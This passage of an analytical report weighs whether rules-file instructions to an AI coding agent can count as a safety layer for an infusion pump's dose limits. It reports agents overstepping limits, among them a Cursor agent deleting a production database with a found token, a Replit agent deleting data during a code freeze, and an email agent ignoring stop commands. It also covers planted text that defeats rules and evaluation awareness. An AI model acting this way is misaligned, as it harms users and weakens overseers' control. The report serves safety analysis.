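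The alarms discussed in the fuel-storage guidance are a close parallel to the pump rule. Operators filling a tank can set them as a reminder that the transfer is nearly finished. The guidance calls these alarms useful but does not accept them as a protection layer, because they usually rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. They can only support the reliability claimed for that operator. The guidance also warns companies to watch for operators who have come to depend on the reminder. Engineers who stop checking the table because they rely on the rules file to protect it would make a similar mistake.

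An instruction treated like these alarms could still lower the estimated frequency of the cause. The no-credit view's comparison of the rule to better bearings in a motor implies almost the same thing. The two views differ mainly over whether the manufacturer may claim a lower frequency because of the rule, and how much lower.

IEC 61511 also suggests a limit. When a hazard is caused by a control system not built to the standard, an analyst may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about once in 11 years of continuous running. The standard does not apply to pumps, but the same limit would restrict what the manufacturer could claim. Suppose the running model would order a dangerous pump rate once every two years without an instruction, and tests showed that the instruction prevented nine out of ten such orders. The test results would imply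 one dangerous order in 20 years, but the manufacturer could claim only one in 11, an improvement of between five and six times.

Some engineers consider a requirement of strict independence too harsh. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls it pessimistic to ignore the partial risk reduction from a layer that depends partly on another. The fuel-storage guidance allows a more detailed analysis to credit a layer that shares components with the cause with a risk reduction of up to a factor of 10, if the company can show sufficient independence. For example, if an automatic gauge fails, the operator who was using it may still count as the responder to a separate alarm. Under the guidance, it is doubtful that an operator who failed to stop the transfer can also be counted on to respond to a later alarm. A model that misreads its input is more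 like the operator who failed to stop the transfer.

The case for limited credit is stronger when someone other than the model makes the first mistake. Suppose a nurse asks the model running the pump for 120 millilitres an hour instead of 12, and the manufacturer has instructed the model to refuse any rate above the table's limit. The nurse's slip and the model's failure to refuse would have few causes in common. If the manufacturer had tested the refusals, it could argue for a risk reduction factor of up to 10, by analogy with an ordinary control system. Because LOPA assesses each cause separately, the same instruction could earn credit against a nurse's slip but none against the model's own misreading.

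The case is less clear when an engineer mistakenly tells the coding agent to raise the limit. The mistake is again someone else's, but the model receives it as an instruction that conflicts with the rule, and it may follow either one.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A plant that wants credit for an operator's response has to train everyone who might need to respond, including backups for illness and holidays. The pump manufacturer cannot inspect the data its supplier used to train the model, so it has to rely on test results instead of a training record. One set of results can cover every copy of the same version in the same setup, whereas each new operator needs separate training. But suppliers can change a hosted model on their own schedule, and Drapeau warns that a company cannot reassess a change it does not know about.

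Accountability does not transfer to the model, which Drapeau argues can share the work with a person but cannot share the signature. The engineer who signs the pump release therefore needs to be good at finding the agent's mistakes, but people tend to trust automated output too readily. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can spot particular errors, such as an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The manufacturer could change one limit in a practice release and see whether the engineer notices. A good result would justify credit for the engineer's review, but not for the instruction.

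Copies of a model are also more likely to fail together than operators are. If operators at 50 plants each fail independently one time in ten, the same alarm at every plant will produce about five failures. Fifty copies of one model could produce none or nearly 50, depending on whether the wording of the input misleads that model. Randomness in the model's output makes the copies' failures only a little more independent. Operators can share errors too, since a wrong procedure can mislead every shift, and the companies in the drills thought operators were similar enough to test only a sample of them. But operators do not all get tired or distracted at the same time, while every copy of a model has the same weights.

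The comparison is weakest for unusual input. Bridges and colleagues exclude any response that requires an operator to diagnose a novel fault, so the credit of 10 covers only rehearsed responses to known alarms, with a troubleshooting guide to follow. The agent gets no alarm when it is about to break the rule, and the rule has to hold during any task an engineer assigns. By the standard for human operators, the manufacturer could claim credit only for situations like those it has rehearsed, such as the faulty test. It could also instruct the agent to stop and ask whenever something looks odd, but that would also rely on the same model following an instruction.

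### Using a second model as a checker

A defender of limited credit could answer the independence objection by adding a second model. The first model proposes an edit, and the second decides whether the edit breaks the rule before the file changes. The second model did not propose the edit and has no failing test to fix, so it is less likely to accept a bad reason for the change. If its decision is binding, the second model acts as a gate, and any credit belongs to it rather than to the first model's instruction.

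A second copy of the same model would add little independence. IEC 61511 addresses a similar arrangement in control systems, where a backup controller takes over if the main one fails. According to Kenexis, the second edition does not consider such a backup independent, because the two controllers share components and firmware, and an undetected fault never triggers the switch. Two copies of a model share all their weights, so the second may repeat the first's misreading instead of detecting it.

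A model from another company would be a better checker, but it has probably learned from much of the same public text and may misunderstand the same comment. Both models could also run on the same cloud service. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes similar cases in chemical plants, where layers are "almost" independent but share electricity or cooling water. An outage would be a serious problem only if the system let edits through, rather than blocking them, while the checker was unavailable.

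The manufacturer has the most control over what the checker reads. If the checker receives the first model's explanation, it also receives the claim that pharmacists approved the 12. If it receives only the proposed edit and the signed limits, it won't see the misleading comment unless the comment is part of the edit. In the fuel-storage guidance, the credit for a cross-check also depends on what the person checks and how independent the check is.

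But with inputs that narrow, the pump no longer needs a second model. A short program can compare the proposed table with the signed one and block any difference, and it cannot misread a comment. A second model is more useful for rules that a program cannot check, such as a rule that the agent should warn a pharmacist about a limit that looks wrong for a child.

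## The case for credit by measured reliability

The pump manufacturer can give its agent thousands of tasks and count how often the agent changes the dose-limit table. If each session takes ten minutes and 50 copies run at once, 3,000 sessions take about ten hours. A chemical plant cannot test an operator's response to an alarm that many times, so its analysts use a cautious round number. On the measured-reliability view, the manufacturer's count should determine the credit. If a particular model, with a particular instruction and set of tools, follows the instruction often enough in a defined use, that combination should receive credit for a matching risk reduction, even if it is more than the factor of 10 an operator usually gets.

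### Why the wording is weak evidence

Neumann and colleagues make most of the argument for testing behaviour. A person who reads "be truthful" draws on a social understanding of the phrase, while a model responds to statistical patterns it learned in training. In 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it to make false claims of a "white genocide", and xAI reversed the change. That year OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's prompt after criticism that the model was too sycophantic. Both fixes had quick effects, but both models needed further adjustments. Prompts clearly influence behaviour, but the only way to find out how much is to look at the outputs.

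A developer could also write a prompt that satisfies a regulator while using fine-tuning to make the model behave differently. Neumann and colleagues therefore want evidence that includes adversarial tests and tests for unnecessary refusals. Testing for refusals matters for the pump because an agent that declined every task involving doses would have a perfect record with the table but would be useless.

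They treat output tests as a minimum and don't propose that passing them should earn credit in a safety argument. Supporters of the measured-reliability view have to propose that themselves.

### FDA's framework for a stated use

FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sketches how the step might work for AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft does not cover the pump's coding agent, but a manufacturer could borrow the method. FDA defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular *context of use*. The context of use sets out what the model does and what other information will inform the decision.

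The framework has seven steps. A company states the question the model will help answer, defines the context of use and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks the fill level of vials, and the company also measures a sample from every batch. A wrong volume would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

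The pump's agent has a high influence on which limits reach patients if the rule is all that protects the table, and a low influence if a release step compares the table with the signed copy. FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for higher risks, so the manufacturer would need its best evidence for the design that relies most on the rule.

If the evidence falls short, the company can test more rigorously or change its modelling approach. It can also add controls, bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, or reject or revise the use. A pump manufacturer that added controls or brought in other evidence would probably end up with something like the file permission or the release check.

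The draft was still not final on 18 October 2026, when the consultancy IntuitionLabs last updated its guide, *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that senior departures at the agency had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

A model inside the pump would be closer to the subject of FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation inspired by how clinicians are assessed. Benchmark tests would come first, followed by confirmation with real patient data or in a clinical setting. FDA also asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty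 before a device goes on sale in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. These are only questions, and FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of whether FDA could require less human review in drug manufacturing as a tool's validated reliability rises. Such a reduction would be a form of credit for measured reliability, but FDA has not said it would allow this.

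### Trained behaviour in a developer's risk report

AI developers already give weight to observed behaviour when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, as one of its main conclusions, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases this conclusion partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an assessment of the current models' behaviour. It expresses its conclusions in words such as "unlikely", which a pump manufacturer could not use in a calculation.

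Anthropic relies on monitoring, sandboxes and classifiers that block actions, as well as on the model's behaviour. In its risk report, it argues separately that these safeguards are likely to mitigate harm if a model misbehaves. The company's rating for this kind of risk nevertheless rose from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The outside check on this argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An assessor of the pump would presumably want to see the test logs as well as a report.

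The report concerns what training has put into a model, not whether the model obeys one sentence in a rules file. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* is closer to the question of instructions. It reports that Anthropic thought prompting could correct Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to complete a task by any means possible. Anthropic was counting on an instruction to reduce a risk, but the story gives no figure for how well it worked.

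### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the rule fails with probability *p* each time the agent would otherwise edit the table. The chance that it holds in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A rule that fails one time in 10 would hold in both of two trials 81% of the time, so two clean trials are very weak evidence that the rule is reliable. The same rule would hold in all of 29 trials only 4.7% of the time.

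To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the manufacturer needs enough clean trials to make (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* at most 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3 divided by *p* when *p* is small. If one breach occurs, the manufacturer can still support the same claim with more trials, provided that it planned for this before it started.

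| Claimed failure probability | Risk reduction factor | Trials with no breach | Trials with one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Above 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | Above 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.001 | Above 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% describes the test, which a rule with a failure probability of *p* or more would pass at most one time in 20. If the team rewords the rule after a breach, it has a new combination to test and must restart the count from zero.

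### What counts as a demand on the pump rule

The trials in the table are *demands*, occasions on which the protection has to work. For the pump rule, a demand is a task in which the agent would edit the table the rule protects if the rule were not there. If an agent changes the colour of a button 2,995 times without touching that table, the results provide no evidence of the rule's reliability.

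The manufacturer can find the demands by running each task with and without the rule. Suppose it collects 1,000 realistic tasks, and the agent without the rule edits the table in 40 of them. With the rule, it never does. The manufacturer has seen 40 clean demands, which supports a failure probability below about 0.072 and a risk reduction factor of nearly 14. If it wrongly counted all 1,000 tasks as demands, it would claim a factor of more than 300. (In practice the agent might edit the table in only some runs of the same task, so the manufacturer should repeat each one and use the average.)

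The 1,000 tasks do support the claim that the agent with the rule edits the table in fewer than 0.3% of tasks like these. This failure rate covers the agent and the rule together, so the manufacturer doesn't need to work out how much the rule lowers it. Most supporters of the no-credit view could accept such a figure, because they already let manufacturers claim a lower failure rate for a motor with better bearings.

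Demands are harder to count once a model is running inside the pump. When a relief valve opens, there is evidence that it was needed, but when the rule keeps the model from giving a dangerous order, there is no such evidence. One solution is *shadow deployment*, in which a device runs in a live workflow without affecting patient care. FDA mentions it as a way to confirm performance. A copy of the pump's model without the rule could read the same patient data as the working model, and a log could record the rates the copy would have ordered. At one dangerous order per pump every two years, though, collecting 299 demands in a year would take about 600 pumps.

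### When the tests do not resemble real use

Suppose one in 20 real demands includes a misleading comment, such as "approved rate for this drug: 12", and the agent always breaks the rule when it reads one. If the manufacturer's 299 test demands contain no such comments, the agent may pass all of them. The result would support a failure probability below 0.01, although the true probability is at least 0.05.

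Drawing test tasks at random from the project's history would help. If a certain kind of demand makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But next year's engineers may write comments that differ from those in the history. The FDA acknowledges the wider problem in its discussion paper, where, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), it accepts that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable.

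The draft framework for drugs requires test data that are independent of the data used to develop the model. Developing an instruction includes rewording it. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings, each with a true failure rate of one in 10, and tests each one 29 times. The chance that at least one passes all 29 trials by luck is 62%. The team therefore needs to test its chosen wording on tasks that played no part in the choice.

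A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that this *evaluation awareness* may be more common than the company believes. A test project that contains only a conspicuous trap is probably easier to recognise than a full copy of the real pump software.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The arithmetic assumes that demands arrive roughly at random, but an attacker looks for the ones that make the rule fail. If only one in 1,000 possible wordings of a planted sentence would make the agent edit the table, the rule would fail one time in 1,000 in random testing. An attacker who tried 1,000 wordings at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked, and could then use it every time.

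The manufacturer should still hire people to attack the agent, because they may find a weakness. If they fail, Anderson's point about tiger teams applies, and their failure can't be used to estimate the next attacker's chance of success. The figures in the table therefore apply only to accidents such as the faulty test. Against planted text, the manufacturer would need a barrier that doesn't depend on the wording.

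### Why 300 steps are not 300 trials

An agent might take 50 steps to fix one bug, and the rule has to hold at every step. Each step builds on the files and messages from earlier steps. If the agent understands at the start that the table is off limits, it will probably leave the table alone throughout, and if it misunderstands, many later steps may share the mistake. So if a manufacturer watches six such tasks and the agent obeys the rule at all 300 steps, that is weaker evidence than 300 independent successes.

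If the result is counted as six trials, it supports only the claim that the failure probability is below 0.39. Repeating one task 300 times has a similar weakness, because it measures how random the agent's behavior is on that task and gives little evidence about other tasks.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, list this dependence among the main obstacles to a numerical guarantee for agents. Statisticians have methods that tolerate some dependence within a sequence, but nobody has yet extended them to agents whose tasks vary in length and pass through several kinds of check. The manufacturer's safest course is to count each separate task as one trial.

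### When the model, prompt or tools change

Evidence of reliability applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and setting that was tested. Even a new tool can invalidate it, for example if the tool runs scripts and so lets the agent edit the table without naming the file. Bensalem and colleagues would keep the structure of a safety argument when the model changes, but re-estimate its probabilities from fresh runs. Neumann and colleagues likewise want tests repeated after updates to a prompt or its setting.

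The change may also be gradual. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a continually improving model moves away from the behaviour that engineers rigorously tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. A model that improves on average may still follow a particular rule less reliably.

Retesting a coding agent takes little effort, so the manufacturer could keep its test demands in the release process and run them whenever anything changes. It would need to replace some of them from time to time, or engineers would gradually tune the rules file to the old ones. A hosted model that changes without notice is harder to handle. In its discussion paper, FDA asks how device manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. It also raises the possibility of a confidential file that a model's developer would submit to FDA and that device companies could refer to. Even with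 both, the manufacturer would still need to test its own instruction on the new version.

Supporters of measured credit might argue that results from earlier versions should still receive some credit. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it cites experience with earlier models, but it also warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The manufacturer can use the old results to decide which tasks to test first. However, 2,000 clean trials of last year's model plus 995 of this year's would not support the same reliability claim as 2,995 clean trials of one model.

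### Why a good number does not confer a SIL

After 299 demands without a failure, the manufacturer can claim a failure probability below 0.01, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band. The rule still does not qualify for a SIL, because IEC 61508 requires control of systematic failures as well as a sufficiently low failure probability.

Suppose a programmer writes the pump's dose check and confuses micrograms with milligrams for one rarely used drug. The check could pass 2,995 trials with other drugs and still accept a thousandfold overdose of that one every time. The measured failure rate depends on both the software and the mix of drugs tested. A hospital that uses the rare drug daily would see a far higher failure rate with the same software.

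The standard therefore requires evidence about how the developer specified, designed, reviewed and tested the software. A reviewer who reads the code might notice the confused units in a few minutes, and correcting the line removes the fault permanently. Nobody can find the equivalent line in a language model, which is one reason many models fall into the class for which TR 5469 recognises no adequate methods. According to Ladkin, the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical methods could in theory replace them, but they were controversial for safety-related software when Ladkin wrote in 2024.

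The required failure rate is difficult to demonstrate for a model in frequent or continuous use. If the model controls the infusion rate all day, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. To claim with 95% confidence that there are fewer than 0.00001 an hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take 34 years with one pump, or less than two weeks with 1,000 pumps. The upper limit for SIL 4 is 1,000 times lower, so the same 1,000 pumps would need 34 years.

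Supporters of measured credit can reply that if nobody can reliably inspect a model's reasoning, measurement is the best evidence available, and refusing it leaves assessors with less information. Bensalem and colleagues agree that a yes-or-no certificate makes little sense for a whole system that contains a language model, and that the target should be probabilities instead. They also argue that testing alone cannot provide systematic assurance, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. These points favour using the measured rate as part of the evidence, alongside a design that limits the effects of untested failures.

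### Building a bound for the whole system

Bensalem and colleagues propose such a design. It divides an agent's safety into three layers, each with a *contract* that states what the layer guarantees, and with what probability, if its assumptions hold. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. The layers correspond to when information becomes available, so the method combines bounds for stages of checking rather than for individual steps of a task.

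Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. Before the robot observes anything, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the institution's rules. The second checks whether the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third limits the robot's movements as it acts, for instance by stopping it when a resident enters the corridor.

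In the pump, the first layer might check the model's plan against the prescription, the second the patient's sensor readings, and the third the rate sent to the motor. Suppose these hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. The simplest bound comes from adding the chances of failure:

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.995 + 0.999 − 2 = 0.984

This is valid even if the layers are not independent. If the manufacturer also knows how often each layer holds when the earlier ones have held, it can multiply those probabilities and get an exact result:

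P(safe) = P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given both)

With conditional values of 0.996 and 0.9995 for the second and third layers, the result is about 0.9855.

The paper also gives an intermediate formula, which takes the first bound and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but the formula is wrong as printed. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of tasks and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. Adding only two of the three pairs would give a valid bound. The error matters most when one language model underlies all three layers, because they are then likely to fail together.

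All these formulas treat the system as safe only if every layer holds, because each layer deals with a different danger. The formulas do not describe a backup, such as a dose check that enforces the same limit as an instruction. Bensalem and colleagues also do not propose credit for prompts. They focus on safeguards outside the model and argue that no amount of prompt engineering can certify facts that emerge only later, such as whether Room 15 is in use.

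They leave three problems open. The first is how to estimate the probabilities, given that an agent's steps depend on one another. The second is that uncertainty accumulates across layers. To claim with 95% confidence that the total failure probability is below 0.01, the manufacturer could use the simplest bound and divide both the 0.01 and the 5% equally among the three layers. Each layer would then need 1,227 failure-free trials, compared with 299 for a test of the whole system at once.

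The second problem is drift, where conditions move away from those tested. In an ordinary contract, the guarantee lapses as soon as an assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the drift. That requires a way to measure the distance between two behaviours, which engineers have for quantities such as time and speed but not for the meaning of a plan. The size of a text edit is a poor substitute, because changing "10" to "12" in a file can raise a dose limit by 20%.

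The third is that the contracts cover only one agent. If a second agent sent the pump's agent a message that the pharmacists had approved a limit of 12, no layer would check where the message came from. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person, but they have not yet worked out how failures shared between agents would affect the bound.

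## How often models break explicit instructions

A manufacturer can claim credit for an instruction only if agents follow it often enough, and keep following it when the task, the wording or the model changes. This is the first point on which the three views differ. Under the no-credit view, compliance is too unpredictable to claim. Under the limited-credit view, claiming the usual maximum, a tenfold reduction in risk, requires the rule to stop at least nine in ten forbidden edits. Under the measured-reliability view, a manufacturer can claim any rate that holds outside the test. Incidents can't establish how often agents comply, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent obeyed, but they show what a breach looks like in practice.

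### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

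To do this, the agent used an API token (a password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. According to Mondaq, the token was meant only for managing website domains, but Railway gave every token permission to perform any operation. With a single call, the agent deleted the volume, which held both the production database and its backups. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that this took nine seconds.

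PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the most recent months of data, but Mondaq reports that the data eventually came back after an outage of more than 30 hours.

The agent had rules against this kind of behaviour, but the press accounts' only source for them is the agent's reply when Crane asked it to explain itself. The reply quoted a rule never to guess, and said the agent had also broken its rules by running a destructive command that nobody had requested. The exact wording of the rules is therefore uncertain, but they were evidently model-level instructions, since nothing stopped the call.

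The model generated the reply, which several outlets called a confession, in the same way as any other output, from an input that now included Crane's question. The reply may show that the rules were in the input when the model answered, but it does not show what caused the deletion or whether the rules influenced the model's output before the call. The token's permissions, the call and the missing volume are the facts that someone can check without trusting the model.

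Mondaq identifies four failures around the agent, and each corresponds to an enforced restriction that PocketOS or Railway could have had.

| Missing restriction | What it would have changed | Pump equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to managing domains | Railway would have refused the deletion | No write access to the dose-limit table |
| A confirmation step or delay at Railway | Someone could have cancelled the deletion | A release that waits for a pharmacist's approval |
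| Human approval for destructive commands | The agent would have had to wait before sending the call | A gate that holds any edit to the table |
| Backups stored apart from the live data | PocketOS could have restored recent bookings | A signed copy of the table that the agent cannot reach |

Railway has since added a delay before deletions. The token limit is the most useful of the four for a safety argument, because it would have worked even if no one had noticed the problem in time.

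### A code freeze and an inbox

In July 2025, a Replit agent that writes and runs software for users deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records. The agent also generated 4,000 fake users. Because the agent was still able to delete the database, the freeze was evidently only an instruction to it.

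In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until told to. The same setup had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the agent appears to have lost the rule when its context was condensed to make room. It began deleting emails and ignored Yue's messages to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer.

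Yue then asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. If the rule had dropped out of the model's context, the model could have produced this answer from Yue's question alone. If the rule was still there, the explanation about condensed context is wrong. Only a record of the model's input at each step could show which happened, and the agent's admission is almost no help in deciding. The agent had also behaved well for weeks on a smaller inbox, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to claim credit from tests.

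None of these was a safety-critical system. All three agents had far more access than a careful pump manufacturer would allow, so the cases are weak evidence of how such a manufacturer's project would go wrong. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the total number of agent runs is unknown. The same is true of the 52 incidents that Ng and colleagues surveyed. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

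### Agents that exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and which actions go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's code in a forum reply, which the user did not authorise, and then reports the correct fix.

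Agents in the sandbox can take the unauthorised action, but they can finish every task without it. The team tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three harnesses, with each model at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. Another language model judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of the 100 the team checked.

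Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an inconvenient procedure (23.5%), than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). The pump's faulty test is an ordinary pressure, so a manufacturer can't assume that the danger comes mainly from attackers.

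The team also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, which gives 720 combinations of task and configuration. At least one breach occurred in 24.3% of those combinations, compared with about 47% if each run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of a breach. Breaches tended to recur in the same combinations, so they look more like systematic failures than chance, although some combinations failed on one run and not on another.

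The 19.2% estimates how often an agent oversteps in a tempting situation when nobody has told it where to stop. It is not a rate of breaking explicit rules, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the agent from seeing any text that would reveal the boundary. *SNARE* (2026) found nearly the same rate, 19.51%, on coding tasks across four agents and five models, but its scenarios were built to elicit such behaviour, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

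### What changes when someone states the limit

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of explicitly stating the scope of the user's consent. They wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differ only in whether the prompt includes this statement. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production credentials.

Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 13 of the 76 scenarios without the statement and in none with it. The count fell from 16 to 3 with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 12 to 3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is good evidence that an instruction can prevent real breaches, so the claim that instructions do nothing is not a good reason to deny them credit as safety controls.

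The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. When they randomised other features of the scenarios, the benefit for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. For MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement, a different random seed gave a breach rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%. At the lower rate, the statement would have cut breaches less than twofold, while the original figures suggest more than fivefold.

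The harness mattered more than the statement. On a larger set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope 27.7% of the time in Claude Code and 1.1% of the time in OpenHands, an open-source harness that requires confirmation before it continues. Qu and colleagues ran these tests without Claude Code's permission gate, so the gap shows how much a harness can contribute but doesn't fairly rank the two products.

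In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tests a situation much like the one at PocketOS, in which an agent with an expired credential can find a more powerful token. Without a rules file, in all five runs, the open-source agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found. With a one-page rules file, no such token reached the service in five runs, but in one of them the agent tried to send an administrator's token to a destructive command, and a gate blocked it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything.

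Written guidance can also improve how teams of agents behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent and eight coder agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. Teams generally caught fewer cases than a single agent did, and with Anthropic's Mythos Preview the gap was 59 percentage points.

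When the manager first wrote a safety specification and shared it with the coders, teams caught about 15 percentage points more cases on average across five Claude models. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety raised the catch rate by about 26 points, and doing both raised it by about 32. The specification alone helped inconsistently across models. It seems to have worked by making the agents' decisions more cautious, and did not lead them to test the finished program more often or find more of its failures.

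The safety lead's role was also text in a prompt, so both remedies are evidence that instructions can help. But telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, although it sounds like a stronger rule. A pump manufacturer that runs several agents should therefore test which agents should receive an instruction as well as its content. However, Srinivasan and colleagues studied a trade-off between two goals, so the gains they measured can't be converted into a failure rate for a prohibition.

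### Obedience to project rules files

Developers usually put an instruction like the pump's in a rules file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested such a file with a rule that is easy to obey and check: start every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked". Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, no agent added the comment when the rule was absent. In the main tests, with the rule in a single file, Sonnet 4.6 added it to 60% to 68% of functions.

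Lengthening the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance, which is surprising because Anthropic warns about files of more than 200 lines. The position of the rule and a contradictory instruction in a second file had no measurable effect either. Compliance did vary widely with the task, from 84.4% when the agent wrote a single button to 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Most maintenance on pump software is more like reworking the sidebar.

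Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%. The decline was uneven and varied between tasks, but at the average rate, an agent that started at 67% compliance would be at about 53% ten functions later. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so someone should replicate it before a manufacturer relies on it.

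*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same rule on newer models and varied the wording. A session was compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment. The table gives the percentage of compliant sessions.

| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you…" | "Never…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
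| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The pump's rule begins with "never", the least successful wording for Sonnet 5. The comparison is imperfect, because the "never" sentence in this test required the agent to add a comment, while the pump's rule requires it to leave a file alone, which is probably easier. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence of each type. Even so, a rewording that a human engineer would consider trivial changed one model's compliance by 54 percentage points, and the best wording was not the same for every model.

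An agent may be most likely to break a rule that forbids its assigned task. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. When a rule required the agent to refuse to contribute, none of the four models complied, even with the rule's exact text in the prompt. An engineer who asks the pump's agent to "make this test pass" creates a milder conflict between task and rule.

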